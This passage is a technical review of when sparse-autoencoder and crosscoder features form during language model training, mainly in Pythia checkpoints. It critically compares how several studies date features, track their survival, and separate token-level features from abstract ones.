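Matching shows which checkpoints share a feature. To date the feature's appearance, a researcher must also decide how strong or complete an early version must be to count. Different rules can give quite different dates for the same feature, and some are biased towards early dates regardless of how the model develops.

### Three dates for one feature

With separately trained dictionaries, researchers usually date a feature to the first checkpoint in its lineage. With a crosscoder, they can use the first checkpoint where the feature's decoder norm passes a cut-off. They can also use a formation score, such as Xu and colleagues' measure of how much more similar activations are among a feature's top tokens than among random tokens. They then date the feature to the checkpoint where its score has risen by a chosen amount.

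The table follows an invented feature for plural nouns such as "people" and "students".

| Step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with its match at the next checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | |
| Decoder norm, share of maximum | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Formation score | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

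Suppose the formation score has to reach half its final value, the norm has to reach half its maximum, and a match in the lineage requires a correlation of 0.5. The feature then dates to step 1,000 by the formation score, step 2,000 by the norm and step 4,000 by the lineage.

The formation score rises as soon as the model places these nouns close together. The norm rises as their shared direction makes up more of the activations. The lineage starts last because it needs an early dictionary with a feature that fires on nearly the same tokens, and the dictionary for step 2,000 might still have separate features for "people" and "students". The dates also depend on the cut-offs. Lowering the norm's cut-off to 0.3 moves its date to step 1,000, and accepting matches at 0.4 moves the start of the lineage to step 2,000.

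The precision of a date also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Ge and colleagues' checkpoints are 488 steps apart just before step 1,000 but about 14,000 steps apart late in training, so the date of a late feature is uncertain by nearly 30 billion tokens. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On their schedule, the decoder norm would date the invented feature to step 10,000, and the lineage probably would too.

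Dates based on the model's predictions can be later still. He et al. tested whether the last-layer hidden states of Pythia-6.9B encode the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. By training step 512, a linear classifier could recover the number almost perfectly from these states, but the model still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance level.

### Most emergent features begin near step 1,000

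Ge and colleagues found two main patterns in the decoder norms of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Initialization features exist at step 0, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly weaken. Most emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at widely varying times afterwards. A few appear only late in training.

Emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M models with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model from the Stanford suite. By that step, the GPT-2 model had been trained on about 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2.1 billion for Pythia. In this comparison, the onset followed the number of weight updates more closely than the amount of text. Two model families are too few to establish a rule, but an onset measured in tokens may not carry over from one training setup to another.

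Most emergent features lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3, and most lifetimes covered more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at that step can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent. If its lifetime is above 60 percent, it was present almost continuously after it formed. Counting checkpoints also understates how long late features last. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and lasts to the end is present for 90 percent of training but at only 12 checkpoints, or 38 percent.

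The evidence that complex features come later is more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked ($p = 0.002$), so peak time accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the ratings. The test used each feature's peak rather than its onset, so complex features may appear no later than simple ones but take longer to reach full strength.

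Ge and colleagues found a clearer order among three types of feature that they identified with fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which fire on many different tokens that follow the same token, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features fire when a pair of tokens starts to repeat. For example, after "Ada Lovelace" has occurred once, such a feature fires on the next "Ada" and helps to predict "Lovelace". Context-sensitive features fire densely throughout a particular kind of passage. Both induction and context-sensitive features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research showed that the attention heads behind induction depend on heads that pass on information about the previous token, so previous-token features would be expected to come first.

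### A statistical phase and a feature phase

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple token statistics, which they call the statistical learning phase, and that the feature learning phase begins once learning more of these statistics would barely reduce the loss.

To test this, they estimated two distributions from 10 million tokens of text: how often each token occurs (unigrams) and how often it follows each possible previous token (bigrams). They then measured how far the model's average predictions $P$ were from the true frequencies $Q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical:

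$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training, and the training loss was close to the entropy of these distributions, the lowest loss a model can reach from such statistics alone. The loss is the stronger evidence that the model had learned only token statistics, because a fully trained model also gets the frequencies roughly right. For example, in a text that alternates between two tokens, the lowest possible loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for a model that uses only their frequencies and zero for one that uses which token follows which. A loss near the bigram entropy therefore indicates that the model makes little use of longer-range patterns.

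However, the bigram entropy is hard to estimate. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, and most of them never occur in a sample of 10 million. Many rare tokens will appear to have only one or two successors, so the estimate is too low.

Ge and colleagues also measured how features share the activation space. For each feature at a checkpoint, they computed a dimensionality, where $\hat d_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one:

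$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Two features of equal length at right angles each have a dimensionality of 1, for a total of 2. At 45 degrees, each has $1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3$, and the total falls to 1.33. A lower total indicates more interference. In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its initialization features to make room for emergent ones.

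That interpretation depends on the crosscoder. Late features can have small decoder vectors at early checkpoints, so part of the dip may reflect how the crosscoder fits those checkpoints. The loss and the divergences don't have this problem because they are computed without a dictionary.

Despite the name "statistical phase", the model already has features before step 1,000. The initialization features are present throughout, and the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B encode subject number by step 512. The evidence supports a change in what drives the loss down, with considerable overlap between the phases.

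### Births and survival

Stecher and colleagues report that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold over the first 1 percent of training and about another 10-fold over the rest. In their appendix, they count each new feature once for every token on which it fires, which gives broad features more weight.

| Steps | Birth events, Pythia-160M | Per step | Birth events, Pythia-410M | Per step |
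|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 | 1,414,000 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154,000 | 17 | 287,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 91,000 | 0.7 | 82,000 | 0.6 |

By these counts, the rate of feature births falls 75-fold from the first interval to the second in Pythia-160M and 44-fold in Pythia-410M. Both figures compare averages over whole intervals, so they cannot show how the rate changed within the first 1,000 steps. They also cannot support the claim that births in those steps precede the broadening of existing features, because the study has no checkpoint within that period.

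Dictionary noise may explain some of the fall. If the model never changed and missed matches produced the same number of false births in every comparison, the rate per step would still fall ninefold, because the second interval is nine times as long as the first. The number of events also fell, by a factor of 8.4 in the smaller model and 4.9 in the larger one. That drop is better evidence of a real slowdown, although the first comparison involves an untrained model, for which dictionaries probably agree less.

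Features that fired on a broad range of tokens were much more likely to survive to the end of training. Stecher and colleagues divided the features live at step 1,000 into quarters by firing entropy, which is high if a feature's activity is spread over many tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the broadest quarter survived, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38 and 0.4 percent.

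A feature had to pass five comparisons to survive. Taking the fifth root of the survival rates gives an average success rate per comparison of 84 percent for the broadest quarter of features and 36 percent for the narrowest. A difference of about 2.3-fold in each comparison therefore produces the 72-fold gap in survival. Dictionary noise could cause much of the difference per comparison, since narrow features are harder to match. Broad features may well last longer in the model too, but only the frozen-model control could show by how much.

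### How a survival rule favours early dates

Stecher and colleagues define persistent carriers as lineages that are stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They argue that these carriers form a lasting core of the model, partly because removing all of them together raises the loss. By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M existed. Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats at that point, compared with about 2.9 at the end.

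The definition itself rules out late features. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three of the six checkpoints, so it can never be a carrier. Stricter versions of the rule exclude more:

| Checkpoints required | Latest possible first appearance | Carriers, Pythia-160M | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | Step 40,000 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| 5 of 6 | Step 10,000 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
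| 6 of 6 | Step 1,000 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

The number of early carriers stays at 37 at every threshold. Their percentage rises only because stricter thresholds remove carriers that appeared later, and it must reach 100 when a carrier has to be present at every checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rise as a sign that the early date does not depend on the threshold.

Step 1,000 has a second advantage because every feature live at that checkpoint counts as present by then, while later checkpoints start new lineages only for features without a match. Suppose the model never changed after step 1,000 and each feature had an 80 percent chance of being matched in each comparison. For every 100 lineages present at step 1,000, about 20 would start at step 10,000 and another 20 at step 40,000. If all of them had the same chance of lasting for four checkpoints, about 71 percent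 of those that did would date from step 1,000, even though all the features were equally old. With a 60 percent chance of a match, the share would be 56 percent. The reported shares of 73 and 59 percent are close to these values, so on their own they are weak evidence of when lasting features form.

The survival figures also do not match the number of carriers. Pythia-160M had 3,198 live features at step 1,000, so the broadest quarter contained about 800. If 43 percent of these survived to the end, about 340 features were present at all six checkpoints, yet the study lists only 37 carriers. An appendix describes carriers as features whose firing patterns contain those of many narrower features. This extra condition may explain the gap, but the stated definition does not include it.

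About a third of the carriers were already weakly active at step 0, meaning that they fired on between 0.1 and 1 percent of the sampled tokens. The share was 31 percent for Pythia-410M and ranged from 35 to about 40 percent for Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training partly amplifies structure in the random weights. A simpler explanation for some carriers is that an untrained model already gives each token its own embedding, so a dictionary could find a feature for a particular token before the model has learned anything. One carrier in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, for instance, responds most strongly to the replacement character that stands in for undecodable bytes.

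### Predicting the carriers from step 1,000

If lasting features are recognisable early, a researcher could select them long before training ends. Stecher and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which features would become carriers, based on six statistics of each feature's firing at step 1,000. The AUROC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M.

This is less useful than it sounds, because carriers are so rare. Only 37 of the 3,198 features in Pythia-160M were future carriers. An AUROC of 0.80 means that an average carrier ranks below 20 percent of the other 3,161 features, or about 630 of them. The reported precision shows what this means for selecting features:

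| Features selected | Future carriers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

The classifier's top 37 features include 4 carriers, where random selection would find about 0.4. The classifier therefore detects a real difference, but a researcher would have to study several hundred other features to find even half the carriers. It also can't help find the 14 carriers that appeared after step 1,000.

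Most of the classifier's accuracy comes from firing entropy. Since broad features are also easier to match, the classifier may partly predict which features the method can track. A good control would be to check whether it predicts equally well which features survive on a frozen model. This would be better than training it on one set of dictionaries and testing it on carriers from a new set, which would not remove the problem because the same kinds of feature would be easy to track in both.

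### Life cycles in the readout

He and colleagues classified features of the readout by the shape of their whole decoder-norm curve instead of a single date. For Pythia, they defined early training as steps 0 to 62 and late training as everything from about step 2,200, placing the boundaries on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out some details of the cut-offs, the classes are:

- **Persistent:** the feature stays near its maximum for most of training, or is at least 45 percent as strong in every period.
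- **Early-decaying:** it reaches half its maximum early, peaks by about step 200 and is clearly weaker late in training.
- **Late-emerging:** it is weak early, peaks after about step 700 and is at least half as strong as its maximum late in training.
- **Transitional:** it has a short peak in between.
- **Mixed:** it fits none of the other classes.

A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end counts as late-emerging under these rules, although it appears in the first 1 percent of training. Stecher and colleagues would call the same feature early. The two studies can therefore seem to disagree about timing when they do not.

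The share of features in each class depends heavily on the dictionary. The weight in the table is the strength of the sparsity penalty.

| Model and dictionary | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 24,576 features, weight 0.3 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Pythia-160M, 8,192 features, weight 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| Pythia-160M, 8,192 features, weight 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
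| Pythia-1B, 24,576 features, weight 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 features, weight 0.6 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

In the main dictionaries, larger models have more persistent features. He and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the models alone, because a stronger penalty raises the persistent share in Pythia-160M from almost zero to 83 percent. The fit with the strongest penalty also used an extra loss term for inactive features, but the persistent share rose steadily across the weaker penalties too.

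The period in which the readout changes most is much more stable. He and colleagues combined six measures of change between checkpoints, including changes in norm and direction, into a score that is high only when all six are high. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600. The peak was higher than expected by chance, which they estimated by shifting each measure in time independently ($p = 0.005$ for the two smaller models and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B). Of their 21 Pythia dictionaries, 20 gave the same period and the other gave the period after it. The peak for OLMo-2-7B fell between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it could have arisen by chance ($p = 0.12$).

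This period overlaps the onset that Ge and colleagues found in middle-layer activations, but at most 2 percent of the readout features peaked within it. Mainly, features that had peaked earlier decayed. A test without a dictionary supports the timing. In Pythia-160M, linear classifiers on the readout rows could recognise all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

The timing also depends on how the model is trained. He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models that differed in the learning rate of the readout. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the median step at which features peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses were within 0.06 nats, so features can form at different times in models that end up about equally good at prediction.

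### Sudden or gradual formation

Researchers disagree about how quickly features form. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used SAEs to study features for semantic categories and reported that these emerge at clear thresholds in training time. Xu and colleagues concluded from smooth curves of formation scores that most features form gradually. Ge and colleagues measured the time from each feature's onset to its peak and found that some form abruptly and others gradually.

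Some of this disagreement comes from the time axis. Xu and colleagues plot their curves against the logarithm of the training step, which stretches early training and compresses late training. The table compares two hypothetical rises on axes that end at step 143,000. The logarithmic axis starts at step 1.

| Rise | Updates | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 to 5,000 | 4,500 | 3% | 19% |
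| Step 50,000 to 65,000 | 15,000 | 10% | 2% |

The early rise looks like a jump on the linear axis and a gentle slope on the logarithmic one. The late rise looks almost vertical on the logarithmic axis, even though it takes more than three times as many updates. A feature that forms within a few percent of training, which other researchers might call sudden, can therefore appear as a smooth curve on a logarithmic axis.

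Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If ten features each appear in a single update, at steps spread evenly between 1,000 and 10,000, their average strength climbs steadily. Xu and colleagues plot individual features, which avoids this problem, but each score is still an average over pairs of the feature's top 25 tokens. If tokens join the group abruptly but at different times, the score will rise smoothly.

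Counting births can make gradual growth look sudden, because a cut-off gives each feature a single birth date, however slowly it grows. If ten features all grow steadily from step 1,000 to step 3,000 and the cut-off is half strength, the count jumps from zero to ten at step 2,000. A burst of births early in training, such as the one Stecher and colleagues report, therefore shows that many features formed in the same period, but not that any of them formed quickly.

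These effects could explain much of the apparent conflict, but not the variation that Ge and colleagues found between features measured in the same way. It is harder to tell whether the steepest rises are truly abrupt, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where most emergent features begin. A feature that is absent at one checkpoint and strong at the next could have formed in ten updates or in several hundred. Finding out would require a new training run with more frequent checkpoints.

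## Token-level and abstract features

Several studies report that language models have features for single tokens early in training and develop features for grammatical classes, meanings and topics later. Inglis described this pattern in 2024, in a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. The project matched features between SAEs for different checkpoints of Pythia-70M and found that simpler features came first. This fits the hypothesis that neural networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones, known as distributional simplicity bias. A later study by Ge and colleagues found a weak tendency for more complex features to peak after simpler ones.

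A token-level feature fires mainly on one particular token, while an abstract feature fires on different tokens that share a meaning or a grammatical role. Researchers define the boundary between the two differently. It is also unclear how much of this division comes from training, because an untrained transformer already has token-level features.

### How studies classify features

The most common way to classify a feature is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly. Xu and colleagues did this by hand, calling a feature concept-level if its tokens relate to a broader idea. One of their examples fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which they read as the concept of user authentication. They acknowledge that such labelling is subjective and hard to scale. A reader who knows little about programming might have called the authentication feature noise. The strongest examples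 can also make a feature look narrower than it is. For example, a feature whose top 25 tokens are all "century" might also fire weakly on "decade" and "era".

A second method counts tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took each feature's top activating texts and computed the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

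$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

The entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires is zero if the feature fires on a single token and $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ if it fires equally on 25 different ones. The calculation involves no judgement about meaning, so anyone who repeats it on the same texts gets the same number, but a feature for 25 related words gets the same score as a feature for 25 unrelated ones.

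The first four features in the table below are based on examples in Xu and colleagues' study, and the last one is invented. The entropies assume 25 equally strong activations.

| The feature fires on | Entropy | Classification by reading |
|---|---|---|
| "century" | 0 | Token-level |
| "firm", but only when it means a company | 0 | Token-level |
| "utilized" (15 times) and "utilizing" (10 times) | 0.67 | Weak concept-level |
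| 25 different words about user authentication | 3.2 | Concept-level |
| 25 unrelated words | 3.2 | Noise |

Morphological features, which fire on different forms of one word or on words with the same ending, fall between the two main classes. Xu and colleagues call them weak concept-level features. Their classification also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. If "utilized" and "utilizing" are separate tokens, a feature that fires on both has an entropy above zero. But a feature for the ending of "elitists" and "capitalists" has zero entropy if "ists" is its own token, even though the feature covers a class of plural nouns.

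In the third method, another language model interprets each feature and writes a label for it. A common way to check a label is to have the model use it to predict where the feature fires in new texts. This method can label thousands of features, but the labels can make a feature seem more abstract than it is. Heap and colleagues list an example from a Pythia-6.9B model with random weights. The feature fires on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark", in all three of its top examples, but its automatic label describes nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

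The checks can also be lenient. Sawmya and colleagues tested each label on five texts that activated the feature and five that did not. They kept it if its F1 score, which combines the rates of misses and false alarms, was above 0.9. With only ten texts, that means the label had to fit all five activating texts and at most one of the others. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 80 percent of texts, with independent errors. Its chance of passing is

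$$0.8^5 \times \big(0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4\big) \approx 0.24.$$

About a quarter of such mediocre labels would therefore count as reliable.

### Phases and patterns in SAE-Track

Xu and colleagues followed the numbered features of their warm-started SAEs for Pythia-410M and described three phases:

- **Initialization and warmup:** token-level features exist from the first checkpoint, while many other activations look like noise.
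- **Emergent phase:** concept-level features begin to form as activations gather around related tokens. The examples come from checkpoints 15 to 21, or steps 5,000 to 11,000.
- **Convergent phase:** both kinds of feature settle into stable meanings.

They also sorted 256 randomly chosen features by how their top examples changed:

| Early in training | At the end | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The same token | Maintaining |
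| One token | A different token, or a concept | Shifting |
| No clear meaning | A token or a concept | Grouping |

Xu and colleagues consider this taxonomy complete because it covered every path they observed. It doesn't include a feature that starts with a clear meaning and ends as noise, or an abstract feature that narrows to one token. Such features may be rare, but the method also makes them hard to find because it excludes features that rarely or never fire. The shifting pattern is the least certain of the three, since the SAE may have reused the same unit for an unrelated feature.

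One token-level feature fired only on the word "firm" throughout training, but became more selective for the sense of "company". Of the six top examples that Xu and colleagues list for step 0, three refer to companies and three use the word to mean "solid" or "resolute", as in "hold firm". At checkpoints 15 to 21, four of the six refer to companies, and one of the other two mentions a firm mattress. At the end of training, all six refer to companies, and several mention law firms.

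Xu and colleagues describe this as a degradation, in which the feature keeps only the word's most prominent meaning. However, another feature may have taken over the second meaning, in which case the model gained a distinction between the two. Either way, the final feature depends on context, which is not apparent from its entropy of zero or the name "token-level".

### The progress measure

To support these readings with numbers, Xu and colleagues measure how similar the activations of a feature's tokens are at each checkpoint. They first find the $k = 25$ tokens, each in its context, on which the feature fires most strongly in the final model. Let $x_a^{(t)}$ be the activation of the $a$-th of these tokens at step $t$. The progress measure is

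$$M(t) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a<b} \cos\big(x_a^{(t)}, x_b^{(t)}\big) \;-\; R(t),$$

where the first term is the average similarity over all 300 pairs and $R(t)$ is the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens at the same step.

A simple model of the untrained network shows why this score starts high for a single-token feature. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part that depends only on the token, with length 2, and a part that depends on the context, with length 1. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, two occurrences of "century" in different contexts have a cosine of

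$$\frac{2 \times 2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8,$$

while two different tokens have a cosine of 0. Now suppose that in the trained model the cosine is 0.9 for two occurrences of the same token, 0.7 for different tokens of the same feature and 0.1 for random tokens. The scores are then:

| The 25 tokens | Pairs with the same token | Score at step 0 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "century" 25 times | 300 of 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
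| "utilized" 15 times, "utilizing" 10 times | 150 of 300 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 25 different words for one concept | 0 of 300 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Xu and colleagues' curves have the same general form. Token-level features typically score high from the start, while concept-level features start lower, rise and level off. Morphological features often lie in between. The overall trend held in the other Pythia sizes and layers they tested, and when they compared lists of SAE feature values instead of raw activations.

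The high starting score of a token-level feature only shows that the untrained model gives the same token similar activations in different contexts. Any other token would score just as high. The middle row of the table has a similar problem, because half of its pairs repeat a token. Xu and colleagues note that this repetition inflates the scores of morphological features. Averaging only over pairs of different tokens would remove the inflation, and the middle row's score would then rise from 0 to 0.6 over training, as the concept's score does.

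The choice of tokens also affects the curves. Because the final SAE groups these tokens together, their score at the end is almost certain to be high, which makes a rising curve more likely than a falling one. The sample would miss a group of tokens that was similar at step 1,000 but later became less so. To find such groups, a researcher could pick the top tokens from an early SAE and follow them through training.

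The baseline can distort the measure too. No cosine exceeds 1, so $M(t)$ is at most $1 - R(t)$. In the small GPT-2 model whose activations became nearly identical early in training, $R(t)$ came close to 1 and the scores of all features dropped to almost zero. The drop reflects a general loss of contrast between tokens and is weak evidence about any single feature.

### A model trained on English and Japanese

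In *How LLMs Learn* (also published as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*), Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained independent SAEs instead of a warm-started chain. The training data for their 1.8-billion-parameter language model contain 950 billion English tokens and 592 billion Japanese tokens. They studied the output of layer 12, halfway through the model, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. They trained the SAEs on Wikipedia text, half English and half Japanese.

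The researchers classified the features in two ways, using up to 50 top activating texts for each. A program labelled each feature English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of the text was in that language, and mixed otherwise. For the first 100 features at each checkpoint, they also judged by hand whether the feature fired on identical tokens, tokens with the same meaning (such as "cat" and its Japanese equivalent), tokens with related meanings (such as "cat" and "dog"), or nothing they could interpret.

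At step 100, a typical feature fired on unrelated fragments such as "Earl" and "pollution". By step 10,000, one feature fired on "known" and another on the Japanese word for equipment. In the final model, one feature fired where an English or Japanese text defined a term, and another on descriptions of the smell, colour or state of a substance. Over the six checkpoints, token-level features became more common between early and middle training, and concept-level features between middle and late training. The share of uninterpretable features fell steadily.

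The share of mixed features was high at first, fell and then rose again. Inaba and colleagues interpret the early mixed features as noise and the late ones as links between the languages. The program's labels don't distinguish the two, because a feature that fires at random on equal amounts of both languages also counts as mixed. Their interpretation therefore depends on the examples they read.

The two trends are also related. English and Japanese mostly use different tokens, so a feature for a single word normally belongs to one language. A rise in token-level features would therefore produce a rise in single-language features even if the model treated both languages alike. A better test of whether single-language knowledge comes first would check, among abstract features only, whether those for a meaning in one language appear before those for the same meaning in both.

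With 100 features per checkpoint, a share of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so small changes between neighbouring checkpoints could be sampling error. Each checkpoint also comes at about ten times the step count of the previous one, so there are none between steps 100,000 and 988,240.

Xu and colleagues found token-level features at step 0, but Inaba and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable features in their early checkpoints. The disagreement could come from differences in model, layer or kind of SAE, or from the timing of the checkpoints. In Pythia, the features that Ge and colleagues trace back to initialization drop suddenly and recover around step 128. If something similar happened in Inaba and colleagues' bilingual model, steps 10 and 100 could both fall within the drop, and the later rise in token-level features would be partly a recovery. Training an SAE on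 step 0 of that model would help settle this.

### Features used for verb agreement

Bayazit and colleagues also labelled features by hand, but only those with the largest estimated effect on subject-verb agreement. They wrote free descriptions instead of using fixed categories. The table lists some of the features from the crosscoder for Pythia-1B and shows how each feature's total effect is divided among the checkpoints.

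| Feature | Description | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The subtoken "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| 4897 | The subtoken "-ists", as in "elitists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| 3852 | The subtoken "man", including in "manned" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| 11274 | Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
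| 14623 | Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The subtoken features matter most at the first checkpoint, while the features for grammatical classes matter most later. This makes sense for the task, because endings such as "-ans" and "-ists" are simple signs that a noun is plural. Recognising "performance" as a noun formed from a verb is harder, since "perform" and "performance" play different roles in a sentence.

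The table shows that a feature for nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) had little effect on verb agreement until after 4 billion tokens. The model may have recognised nominalisations earlier, but the table cannot show this because a crosscoder gives each feature one firing pattern for all three checkpoints. Simple features do not always lose their importance. Feature 3852 had almost none of its effect at the middle checkpoint but nearly half of it at the last. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their annotations are partly subjective and that early features are often the hardest to interpret.

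A related trend appears in BLOOM-1B, a model trained on many languages. Early features often served one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English, while later ones more often served several. One measure of this is how much the ten most important features for number agreement overlapped between languages. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion training tokens, a little lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and clearly higher at 341 billion. The features that Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

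However, some abstract features in BLOOM were important from the first checkpoint. One fires on relative pronouns in five languages, including "that" in English and "que" in French, and its effect was almost equal at all three checkpoints. Another fires on words for "boss" or "chief" in several languages and had 36 percent of its effect at 6 billion tokens. Features that link languages can therefore become useful quite early, since 6 billion tokens is less than 2 percent of 341 billion.

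### When subject categories appear

Sawmya and colleagues looked at much broader categories, such as physics, law and history. They gave Pythia-12B about 26,000 exam questions from two benchmarks and kept the activation at each question's last token. They then trained an SAE with 512 features on the final model and applied it backward to 25 checkpoints.

Fewer than 3 percent of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, compared with over 99 percent at the end. Most of the increase came in bursts, including 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Concepts in physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps. Those in history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000, after which their activity rose steeply.

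These dates are hard to interpret because a final dictionary applied to earlier checkpoints can miss features that had a different direction then. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, but the model is unlikely to have lost a third of its subject knowledge and regained it within 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features, which would be consistent with a change in their directions.

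The SAE also keeps only the largest feature for each question, so in effect it sorts the questions into groups, even when the model is untrained. If the early activations are all similar, nearly every question will have the same feature, and most concepts will appear to be missing. The low share at the start may therefore show only that the model gave the questions similar activations, not which subjects it could tell apart.

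An active feature is also not reliable evidence that a model has learned the subject in the feature's label. Features for physics and law were already active after a handful of training steps, when the model knew nothing about either subject. Sawmya and colleagues attribute this early activity to the frequency of numbers, symbols and formal language in the training data. But this early in training, a feature labelled "Mathematical Problem Solving" could be responding to particular tokens near the end of a question.

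Sawmya and colleagues also matched features to subjects loosely, assigning a feature to a subject if a language model placed its label and the subject's name close enough together. "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts towards both biology and chemistry, and "Comparative Analysis" is one of the three best matches for history. The study gives stronger evidence that broad categories become easier to separate during training, and weaker evidence that history comes later than physics.

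### Token features in untrained models

At step 0, the random embeddings of different tokens are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose the embeddings have length one and the rest of the activation is small. An encoder vector of length one that points along the embedding of "papers" then gives a dot product of about 1 on that token and close to 0 on every other. With a bias of −0.5, the feature fires only on "papers", even though the model has not yet been trained.

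When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights, many features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretation for them.

Heap and colleagues extended the test to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs for five versions of each model:

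- the trained model
- the published checkpoint at step 0
- a model with all weights replaced by random ones of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and readout left in place
- a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge where the features fired. In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random weights as for trained ones, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the labels worked less well for random weights than for trained ones. The sample from step 0 of Pythia-6.9B included features for "papers" at layer 4, "trainers" at layer 12 and "Fest" at layer 16.

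The control has trained weights but no fixed embedding for each token, and its features are hard to interpret. The models with random weights have fixed embeddings and many single-token features. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to matter more for such features than training does. These features can survive later random layers. If an activation is a sparse sum of token directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, a sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and another is that random networks make their inputs sparser.

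Entropy separated the trained models from the random ones better than the labels did. It rose with depth in the trained models, where later layers had more features that fired on many tokens, but stayed low in the random models. Some features of the trained Pythia-6.9B had both high entropy and an accurate label, as one would expect of an abstract feature. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained models.

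Single-token features are present at step 0, but different dictionaries may not reliably find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any stable features in a GPT-2 model with random weights, possibly because their dictionaries had 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With too few features to cover every token, two dictionaries may cover different tokens or combine them differently.

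### Present first or learned first

The claim that token-level features come first can mean either that they are present at the earliest checkpoint, before any abstract ones, or that training creates them first. The studies of untrained models support the first meaning well but weaken the usual evidence for the second.

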